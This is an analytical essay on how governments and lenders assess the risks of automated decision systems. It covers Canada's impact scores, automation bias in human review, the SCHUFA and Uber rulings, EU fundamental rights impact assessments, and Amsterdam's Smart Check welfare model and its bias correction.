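One published assessment, in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a system that uses machine learning to manage work on employment insurance files. The system is at Level I, with a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score was too low to reduce the raw score, so the current score is also 30.

The department probably used an earlier version of the questionnaire, which an older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes as having 51 risk questions and a maximum raw score of 126. A score of 30 is 24% of that maximum, three points short of Level II. It is only 18% of the current maximum, 14 points short of Level II. The questions have also changed, so the same system might not score 30 today, and scores from different years are hard to compare.

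One or two answers could account for three points, but the effect would be considerable. At Level I, the department needed no outside review and did not have to tell clients that it was using the system. One safeguard in the assessment is that officers will recalculate a claim if the client asks about the file. This protects only clients who suspect that something is wrong, and they are less likely to suspect it if nobody has told them about the system.

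### Compliance and consistency

Outsiders can examine the scores only if departments complete and publish the assessments. In 2024 the Tracking Automated Government register, compiled by Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University in Ontario, listed about 300 automated tools, nearly all federal, while departments had published fewer than 20 impact assessments. The public could therefore examine little of the government's automation through the assessments. The difference between the two counts does not measure non-compliance, because many of the tools were older than the directive or made no decisions about people.

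The government had published an early version of its own AI register by November 2025. The compilers used the impact assessments as well as answers to parliamentary questions and requests under the access to information law.

Two teams could also describe the same system honestly but disagree about whether its effect on economic interests is "moderate" or "high". A civil servant may rate the effect of a delayed payment as moderate, while a claimant with no savings would rate it as high. The Treasury Board has written a guide to completing the questionnaire, partly to "improve the consistency and quality of questionnaire responses". The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that tracked changes to the questions and scoring, reports that the team in charge calls the assessment a work in progress.

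A direct test would be to give several teams the same project file and compare the levels they reach. A difference of a few points between teams would not matter for a system at 40% or 65%, but it would for one at 50%, where a single answer can decide whether a person has to make the final decision.

### Do human reviewers catch errors?

Requiring a human decision at Levels III and IV helps only if people notice when the software is wrong, and experiments give reasons to doubt that they will. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was highly reliable but occasionally failed. When the aid did not announce an event, these students missed about two-fifths of the events, while students without an aid missed almost none. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed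 it about two-thirds of the time, even though the instruments showed it was wrong.

A later experiment was closer to official decisions than the study of students in a flight simulator. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people recruited online to predict how risky it would be to release defendants before trial. Participants who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the software alone, and they could not judge the accuracy of the software or of their own predictions. The scores also influenced them unequally, pushing predictions up for Black defendants and down for white ones. A human reviewer can therefore add bias to the software's errors.

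In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. The civil servants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In an earlier experiment, other participants had been more likely to follow advice when it matched a stereotype about a group, but the civil servants were not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal.

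The most encouraging evidence comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), which studied real decisions by staff at an American child welfare hotline about which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made the software show wrong risk scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and other records, so they could assess the family without relying on the score.

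That independent information probably matters a great deal. The invented agency wrongly refuses 20,000 claims because its matching software cannot handle one type of surname. A reviewer who sees only the message "no matching record" has no reason to overturn the refusal, and neither does a second reviewer who sees the same message. A reviewer who also sees the claimant's identity card could spot the fault within minutes and report it, which would protect everyone else with that type of surname.

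Review also takes time. Suppose the agency refuses 200,000 claims, 20,000 of them wrongly. Reviewing each refusal for ten minutes would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 full-time staff for a year. If the reviewers catch 60% of the wrongful refusals, 8,000 remain. If they also overturn 5% of the 180,000 correct ones, the agency pays 9,000 people who are not entitled to the money. Reviewers who confirm almost everything would cost the agency less, but might catch only 1,000 of the wrongful refusals.

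The number of refusals that reviewers overturn is a poor measure of how well they catch errors. A reviewer who overturned one refusal in ten at random would look active but would catch only a tenth of the errors. A department at Level III could find out how much protection the human decision provides by mixing files with known errors into the normal workload and counting how many the reviewers find. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures.

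### The European rule on automated decisions

European law also relies on human involvement, but it starts from the decision's effect on a person and uses no score. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Such decisions are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent.

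Where an exception applies, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A human might therefore become involved only after the refusal, and only if the person asks. An article on a later case in the trade publication PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, cites a survey by the Dutch data protection authority (AP) in which almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a human to intervene.

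The word "solely" seems to let an organisation easily avoid the rule by having a computer produce a score and a person act on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) dealt with a version of this problem. A German woman could not get a loan after SCHUFA, a credit information company, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. The company told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also argued that its clients, such as banks, made the actual decisions.

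The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not get a proper explanation, because SCHUFA would have no duty to give one and the bank generally would not know how the score was produced. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even when nobody invokes it.

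The German court still had to decide whether national law contained a valid exception, so SCHUFA had not lost the whole case (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). The judgment also concerned a score that one company passed to another. Its reasoning suggests that an agency should not be exempt either if its caseworker nearly always follows a score from the agency's own software, but the court did not have to settle that. According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), European data protection authorities had already taken this view in their 2017 guidelines, which required human involvement to be more than "a token review".

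Canada's directive avoids this problem of scope by covering partial automation. The problem returns at Level III, where a human "must" make the final decision but could still approve whatever the software recommends.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the rule. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an official summary published that October, the regulator found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from the platform while their accounts were blocked. Uber also did not tell them enough about the automated decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the AP handled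 it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

The French regulator CNIL, which cooperated on the case, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" (*Automated decisions*, 2026). Uber disagrees and has appealed. A spokesperson said its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a news report republished by Euronext. The AP says Uber has since ended the violations.

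The number of drivers affected is unclear. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports Uber's statement that 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions, for which the AP has published no total. A short suspension is easier to reverse than a permanent removal, but either may seriously harm a driver whose rent is due soon.

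In an earlier case, Uber did have people reviewing decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* summarises a 2023 judgment about drivers Uber had dismissed. The court found that the human reviews were only "a symbolic act" and did not let Uber rely on them. A regulator can fairly easily establish that no human took part in a decision, but to show that a review was symbolic, a court has to look at what the reviewers knew, how much time they had and whether they could change the outcome.

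Regulators have begun to set out such criteria. In guidance published in July 2025, the AP expects human assessors to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to the *Netherlands* entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of policy changes. In an earlier draft, the AP also said that assessors must have real authority to overrule the algorithm. The hotline staff who resisted wrong scores could both consider such factors and overrule the algorithm.

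The law may soon require less human involvement before a decision. Since February 2026, the UK has allowed most significant automated decisions as long as safeguards are in place, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. People would then depend more on review after the decision. A driver whose account is restored on review would still need compensation for the income lost in the meantime.

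## The EU's fundamental rights assessment: severity judged right by right

Canada's questionnaire can assign a moderate level to a system that threatens people's livelihoods if the system scores few points elsewhere. A method written for the European Commission's research department avoids this by rating the risk to each fundamental right separately and never combining the results. The EU's AI Act will soon require lenders, among others, to assess how their software affects these rights. A credit-scoring system can discriminate against some applicants, collect more information about them than the lender needs, and keep them from buying a home. A change that reduces one of these harms may increase another.

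### What the Act requires

The AI Act distinguishes between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud.

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for intended use and predictable misuse, and take measures until the residual risk is acceptable. Design changes come first, then controls, then information and training for deployers. ISO/IEC recommend almost the same order for physical hazards. The Act does not define how much residual risk to a right is acceptable.

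Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. These are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, according to CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a report from a Spanish consumer federation. A lender has to describe:

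- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system may affect;
- the specific harms those people may suffer;
- how humans will oversee the system;
- what the lender will do if a harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The lender then notifies the authority that supervises the market. The lender does the assessment because the provider often cannot know how a low score will affect an applicant. The same score might keep one person from getting a phone contract and another from getting a mortgage. Responsibility may be less clear when, as with SCHUFA, one company produces the score and another refuses the loan.

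Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin who helped draft the article, told APDCAT, Catalonia's data protection authority, that the Act gave little weight to fundamental rights and focused on product safety. He and a colleague had worked with the European Parliament's negotiating team on a much broader text, which was "somewhat watered down" in the political negotiations. The final article lists what an assessment must contain but gives little guidance on judging how serious a harm is.

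### The delay to December 2027

Both duties were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that EU lawmakers had separated these changes from a larger package and fast-tracked them so that they would take effect before the original deadline.

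The main argument for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Without standards, providers would have had to guess what compliance required and perhaps redo the work later. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Some member states had also not yet set up authorities to enforce the rules.

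*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) objects that the delay does too little for companies. It argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". If Raposo is right, lenders and providers will face the same problems in 2027.

Another objection is that loan applicants have to wait 16 months longer for the protection, and some may never get it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Omnibus clarified the grace period for systems already on the market by the new date. The rules apply to these systems only if their design later changes significantly. A lender that introduces a scoring system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could avoid the assessment.

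The missing harmonised standards are also a better reason to delay providers' duties than lenders'. A lender's assessment covers its own customers and how it uses the system, and organisations in Catalonia have completed such assessments without harmonised standards. However, a lender that buys software needs information from the provider about how the software works, and the provider's duty to supply it has moved to the same date. An earlier deadline would therefore have been easiest to justify for banks that build their own scoring systems.

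### What makes a harm to a right severe

Most methods for assessing human rights risks draw on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, the severity of an impact depends on its scale, scope and "irremediable character". Scale means how grave the impact is, so losing a home is worse than going without a new phone. Scope means how many people it affects. Irremediable character concerns whether anyone can restore those people to the position they were in before, or one equivalent to it. If a bank wrongly refuses a mortgage and approves it a month later, somebody else may already have bought the house.

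Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, builds on these principles in a note for researchers applying for EU funding. The Commission's research department published it in May 2026 with a legal notice that it "does not constitute official EU guidance". Mantelero describes the method as aligned with the AI Act, but following every step would not guarantee that a bank complied with Article 27. The websites cited in the note date from early 2024 or before, and Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, points out that it does not mention the new deadlines. An annex to the note lists credit scoring among the uses of AI that can affect consumer protection rights.

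An assessor first identifies the rights that a system may affect, then rates four factors for each right as low, medium, high or very high. The probability of harm and people's exposure to it determine the likelihood. The gravity of the harm and the effort needed to overcome it determine the severity. The assessor combines likelihood and severity into an overall level for each right, but does not give it a number or calculate a total for the system.

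Mantelero also led the development of APDCAT's model, which uses the same four factors. *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) defines the model's levels roughly as follows.

| Level | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort to overcome the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Unlikely | Few of the people concerned | Minor | Little, such as time spent correcting information |
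| Medium | May occur | Some of them | Significant | Some difficulty, such as extra costs or stress |
| High | Probable | Most of them | Serious | Serious difficulty, such as financial loss or worse health |
| Very high | Highly probable | Nearly all of them | Serious or even irreversible | Impossible to overcome, such as lasting illness or death |

The scale has four levels so that assessors have to decide whether a risk belongs in the upper or lower half. Mantelero told APDCAT that with three or five levels, they would tend to treat the middle one as a catch-all.

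Gravity corresponds to scale in the UN principles, and effort to whether the harm can be remedied. Scope, the number of people affected, is part of severity in the UN principles. In this assessment it becomes exposure, which contributes to likelihood and is measured as a proportion of the people on whom an organisation uses the system. The invented benefits agency's 20,000 wrongful refusals affect only 1% of its claimants, so exposure is low. Under the UN principles, 20,000 people would be a reason to call the harm severe.

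The proportion also depends on whom the assessor counts. An assessor who counted only the minority that suffers all these refusals would probably rate exposure as medium. Mantelero and colleagues ask assessors to consider a group's vulnerability and dependence when they rate gravity. But assessors can do this only if they know the group exists, and they won't learn that from a fault nobody has noticed.

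The method also keeps some arithmetic, although it rates factors in words. To combine two factors, the assessor uses a grid of 16 cells, one for each pair of levels. The person who assigns a rating to each cell decides how far an easy remedy can compensate for a grave harm. Using words avoids the false precision of FMEA's risk priority numbers, and with so few levels the choices are easy to inspect. But the grid still allows factors to offset each other within a single right, which the method does not allow between rights.

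### HUDERIA and the Catalan tool

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its own method, HUDERIA, in November 2024. This voluntary guidance covers democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. A team first examines the system's context and design for signs of risk and decides whether a full assessment is necessary. It identifies and consults the people the system may affect, assesses the possible harms, and plans mitigations and remedies. It repeats the process as the system or its surroundings change.

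HUDERIA stays closer to the UN principles on severity. The team considers scale, scope and reversibility, along with probability, so the number of people affected is still a reason to take a harm more seriously. Because HUDERIA also covers democracy and the rule of law, it could include harms that no individual applicant suffers. For example, if the country's lenders all bought the same scoring software, one private company's view of a good borrower would decide who could own a home. An assessor who went through each applicant's rights in turn could easily miss that concentration of power.

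In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) criticises Canada's questionnaire and the Alan Turing Institute's early proposal for HUDERIA. In the interview with APDCAT, he objects more broadly that most models of this kind have too many variables and questions. The Catalan model uses a short questionnaire to describe the system and its context, and leaves most of the judgement to experts.

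APDCAT (2025) describes a model that a network of data protection officers developed and tested on four real cases. The cases were software that predicts students' results and dropout risk, a tool to support staff management, cancer treatment based on medical images, and a voice assistant for older people. CaixaBank, a large Spanish bank, took part, but none of the published cases concerns credit scoring. People with suitable experience completed the first round of assessment, mitigation and reassessment in two or three meetings of up to three hours each.

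This is good evidence that the assessments are practical, but much weaker evidence that they are right, since nobody knows which harms the participants overlooked. Each case went through an internal analysis, a discussion with an expert in the method, a discussion with specialists from the other organisations, and a final internal review. None of these stages includes students, patients or older people, although the questionnaire asks which groups the organisation should involve, and Mantelero and colleagues say their participation can help. HUDERIA makes consultation a larger part of the work.

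In October 2026 APDCAT turned the model into free software. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes its six steps, which go from a description of the system to a list of affected rights, four ratings for each right, mitigations and a recalculated residual risk. The program runs on the user's own computer and produces a report. APDCAT warns that the results depend on the information and assessments the organisation enters. For example, a lender that rates the gravity of every refusal as minor will get a report showing low risks.

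*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the civil society group ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns that reducing the assessment to a simple checklist would be "inherently dangerous". Software probably makes a checklist more tempting, but it can also help a small organisation that would otherwise do almost nothing.

Who does the assessment may matter more than which tool they use. Mantelero recommends data protection officers because many organisations already have one and they are used to assessing impacts. The AI Act also lets a deployer build on an existing data protection assessment. But in a note for researchers quoted by Rijo, Mantelero finds that other rights get limited attention in such assessments, and that describing everything in terms of data protection obscures the reasoning about those rights. An officer who checks a credit-scoring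 system may know how long a bank can keep a payslip but have little experience of recognising indirect discrimination. Mantelero thinks the right training is enough to close this gap.

### A credit-scoring system before and after mitigation

The following example is illustrative and does not come from Mantelero's note. A bank receives 100,000 loan applications a year, 5,000 of them from people who recently moved to the country and have no local credit history. The bank trained its scoring system on past customers, few of whom were newcomers, and the system gives lower scores to applicants without a credit history. Of the 4,000 newcomers who would repay a loan, it refuses 1,600. Many belong to ethnic minorities, so the bank may be discriminating indirectly.

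The bank considers two measures. Newcomers would give the bank a year of current-account statements, so that the system could use their salary and rent payments. Anyone the system still refused could send further documents to a loan officer and get a new decision within a week. The bank expects wrongful refusals to fall from 1,600 to 400. But bank statements also show donations to a mosque, payments to a therapist and union fees, and the system might learn to use these too.

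The table gives one possible set of ratings for the rights to non-discrimination and data protection, considering only newcomers. It combines two levels by taking the one halfway between them, or the higher of the two middle levels if none is exactly halfway. This rule is a simplification for the example.

| Right | System | Probability | Exposure | Likelihood | Gravity | Effort | Severity | Overall |
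|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Original | High | Medium | High | High | High | High | **High** |
| Non-discrimination | With both measures | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Low | Medium | **Medium** |
| Data protection | Original | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | **Medium** |
| Data protection | With both measures | Medium | Very high | High | Medium | High | High | **High** |

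A discriminatory refusal is as grave after the change as before, but fewer people suffer one and it is easier to put right. The effort of putting it right falls from high to low because a refused applicant, who previously had to take a more expensive loan elsewhere, may now only need to provide a few documents and wait a week. For data protection, exposure rises to very high because nearly every newcomer has to hand over statements.

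The measures would lower the bank's rating for one right from high to medium and raise its rating for the other from medium to high. The average across the two rights would stay the same, so a manager who saw only the average, and not the separate ratings, would conclude that the measures had no effect.

The bank could then consider a design in which newcomers' own banking apps calculate their average income and the share of rent they have paid on time, and send the bank only these two figures. The bank would never receive the statements, so the data protection risk could return to medium. The risk to non-discrimination would also stay at medium if the two figures predicted repayment about as well as the full statements did, which the bank would have to test. Mantelero and colleagues intend assessments to include several rounds of rating and redesign like this before anyone uses the system.

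The levels are coarse, however. If the bank halved the wrongful refusals from 1,600 to 800 a year, they would still affect "some" of the newcomers, and exposure would still be rated medium. A report that also gave the number of wrongful refusals would show the improvement.

If the assessor counted all 100,000 applicants instead of only newcomers, the original system's 1,600 wrongful refusals would affect 1.6% of them. Exposure to discrimination would become low and the likelihood medium, but the overall level would stay high because the severity is high. An assessor who also rated the effort as low, reasoning that applicants can always try another bank, would lower the overall level to medium even though the bank had changed nothing.

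### When rights conflict

Mantelero and colleagues derive the ban on averaging from fundamental rights law, which requires an assessor to consider each right independently. In their example, a system has a small impact on data protection and a large one on freedom of expression. The two cannot be averaged into a "medium" overall impact, because a small intrusion on one right does not compensate for a large intrusion on another. Courts reason similarly. If a bank refused an applicant because of her ethnic origin, the fact that it had kept her data secure would not defeat her claim.

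The rule does allow some comparisons. An assessor can see which version of a credit-scoring algorithm has the smaller impact on non-discrimination, and can deal with a right at very high risk before one at low risk. Similarly, under the UN principles, a company that cannot address all its impacts at once should begin with the most severe and those that a delay would make impossible to remedy.

But knowing which risk to address first does not resolve a conflict between rights. Suppose the banking apps could not calculate the two figures, and the bank had to choose between the original system and the one that reads bank statements. Each system puts one right at high risk and the other at medium risk, so the levels give no reason to prefer either. They would be little more help if one system posed a single "very high" risk and the other posed three "high" risks.

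Mantelero and colleagues leave such choices to a separate balancing test, used after the ratings to decide which interest should prevail. In one of the Catalan cases, the participants accepted some impact on students' privacy because the software benefited their right to education. The test can therefore make a risk acceptable without reducing it. Separating the two steps is useful because a reader can see that the privacy risk remained and that someone decided to accept it.

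The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights provides part of the test. A limit on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate. The necessity requirement often rules out an option, so no one has to weigh one right against another. If the two figures from a banking app work as well as the statements, reading the statements is unnecessary. Proportionality is harder to assess because someone has to judge whether a fairer chance of a loan justifies an intrusion into a year of private spending.

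Lawmakers can also settle a conflict in advance. A bank may need data about ethnic origin to test whether its system discriminates on that basis, but data protection law restricts the use of such data. The Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This removes one reason for not testing, though the bank must still decide how to treat bank statements.

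The bank does the balancing first, and it earns money from the loans. Newcomers might prefer to hand over their statements and get a mortgage, or might find the demand humiliating when other applicants do not face it. The bank can offer them a choice, but agreeing to the intrusion means little if they would be denied the loan for refusing. Article 27 does not require the bank to ask newcomers what they think, although the supervisory authority that receives the result could question the bank's reasoning.

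Under another rule in the Catalan model, if the law requires a feature that affects a right, the assessor must treat the risk as acceptable to the extent that the system meets the legal requirement. This is understandable, since a bank cannot ignore the law because of its own assessment, but the rule deserves caution. The Dutch benefits office could have used the same argument to defend its all-or-nothing repayment rule while the highest court supported it. Assessors could at least record the severity of such a harm and report it to those who can change the law.

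Separate ratings for each right can still be numerical. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* proposes FRIAct, a tool that combines a questionnaire with scores for severity and probability to quantify the risk to each right in the EU Charter. Numbers make it easier to notice small changes, such as the bank's 800 fewer refusals, but they have the same problems as FMEA's scores if the levels behind them are only ranked. They also provide no way to determine how many points of privacy are worth a point of equality.

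A risk level, whether in words or numbers, is also not a judgement that a right has been respected. A bank that refuses an applicant because of her ethnic origin can be acting unlawfully even if this happens only once in 100,000 applications. A low rating means that the bank has other risks to deal with first, but the applicant can still take the bank to court.

### What an average of 272 experts can support

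By contrast, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) averaged severity in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they asked 272 AI experts to assess 24 kinds of risk, including discrimination, loss of privacy, cyberattacks and the concentration of power. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the others wrote, and can then revise their answers.

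The experts assigned probabilities to outcomes over the next five years on a severity scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The experts considered one scenario in which organisations and governments carried on as they were and another in which they adopted pragmatic mitigations. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome without new mitigations, and five risks remained above 10% with them.

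Two risks had a mean severity of 3.49 without new mitigations: AI with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people, and competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems. But the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and competition 16.6%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may not mean much. Still, Saeri and colleagues were right to report the chance of catastrophe separately, because mean severity can hide it.

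Averaging many experts' answers to the same question can conceal disagreement, but unlike averaging across rights, it does not let an improvement in privacy cancel out discrimination. The severity scale itself raises the problem that Mantelero wants to avoid, because it places ten areas of harm on the same five levels. At the catastrophic threshold, a million deaths correspond to $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. "Substantial" harm starts at one casualty or $1 million, so the exchange rate between people and money differs by a factor of ten between the two levels, and nobody seems to have chosen either rate deliberately.

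Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across areas. For example, an authoritarian regime that nobody could remove might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also warn that experts may have focused on the harms that were easiest to quantify, and that the figures summarise beliefs rather than measured frequencies. A small change to the scale could move a risk above or below 10%.

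The results can help a government or a foundation decide which broad risks to examine first. They also record what a large group of experts believed in late 2025 and where they were unsure. The experts considered users and the general public the most vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered finance one of the three most vulnerable sectors.

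A lender cannot use the averages to decide whether its treatment of newcomers is acceptable. They describe the whole world over five years, and the scale distinguishes harms properly only at sizes that no single bank's refusals are likely to reach, so a ruined mortgage application would be too small to register.

The Delphi procedure would be more useful to the bank than the study's numbers. Several assessors, including some newcomers, could rate each right independently, compare their reasons, and then rate it again. If loan officers still rated the effort of overcoming a refusal as low and newcomers rated it as high, the bank should publish both ratings and find out what happened to the people it had refused.

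## Amsterdam's welfare model: testing whether a mitigation works

Before launch, a lender that expects a redesign to cut its wrongful refusals can test that prediction only on old applications. Amsterdam went further with a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. It found bias in the model, corrected it on past data, and then tried the corrected model on real applicants. In 2025 Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, published an inquiry into the project with *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*.

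### What the city built

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to the investigations department. Investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and this may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished by the Pulitzer Center.

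In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over caseworkers' first selection of cases to investigate. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. In one internal document, the city projected that the system would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, because errors caught at the start would not lead to debts.

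The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic of an application so that staff can see what raised the score. It used 15 characteristics, among them the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. A score above 0.56 led to an investigation. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic origin.

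The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had found more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare (Lighthouse Reports, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

The safeguards would have satisfied most of the frameworks in the previous sections. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an AI impact assessment. One enforcement officer would check each flag, a second would investigate, and an employee of another department would decide. Staff were trained not to trust the model too much. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved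 the project. The city also consulted the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam.

### Measuring who is wrongly flagged

A model can be wrong about people in several ways, and each gives a different measure of bias. Lighthouse Reports calculated four of these measures for the city's original model.

| Measure | Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the whole group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
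| False discovery rate | Of the people it flags, what share does it flag wrongly? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Of the people who need no investigation, what share does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of the measures and against Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across groups. It thought the false discovery rate was too narrowly about efficiency.

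This choice is defensible, but equal false positive shares for the two groups can still leave individuals with unequal risks. The figures imply that about 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants in the data needed no investigation, compared with about 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. If the city had brought both groups to a false positive share of 13.7%, or 137 people in 1,000, a Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would have had a 26% chance of a needless investigation (137 out of 530), and a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong a 34% chance (137 out of 403).

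The measures conflict because the groups differ in how often investigators found something. If *p* is the share of a group that needs investigating, *D* the false discovery rate and *T* the share of problem cases that the model catches, then:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *D* / (1 − *D*) × *T*

In Amsterdam's data, *p* was about 0.60 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.47 for Dutch ones. Even a model with the same *D* and *T* for both groups would have had a false positive rate about 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. No imperfect model could have closed all the gaps between the groups, but a more accurate model can narrow several at once, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the trade-off when it concludes that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

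### The first model and its correction

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

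The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' selections, which few organisations do before they automate. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging more women and more Dutch nationals. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

To correct it, the developers reweighted the training data. A learning system adjusts itself to make as few errors as possible on past cases, and it normally counts every case equally. Reweighting makes some cases count more than others. In the invented example below, 1,000 past investigations found problems with 40% of Western applicants and 60% of non-Western ones, or 48% overall.

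| Group and outcome | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, problem found | 240 | 1.20 | 288 |
| Western, nothing found | 360 | 0.87 | 312 |
| Non-Western, problem found | 240 | 0.80 | 192 |
| Non-Western, nothing found | 160 | 1.30 | 208 |

Each weight is the number of cases there would be if nationality and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number. In the first row, the expected number is 48% of 600 Western applicants, or 288, and the actual number is 240, so the weight is 288 ÷ 240 = 1.2. After weighting, both groups have a problem rate of 48%, so characteristics common among non-Western applicants are less useful to the model for predicting problems. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions as in this example.

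The method does not identify which past findings were mistaken. If caseworkers or investigators had been unfair to 50 particular people, those 50 records would still be wrong, and the weights would only offset their average effect. The weights also change the scores of people who share the same characteristics but have nothing to do with the original problem. Full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants, and the difference grew after reweighting. A spokesperson confirmed that the city's bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

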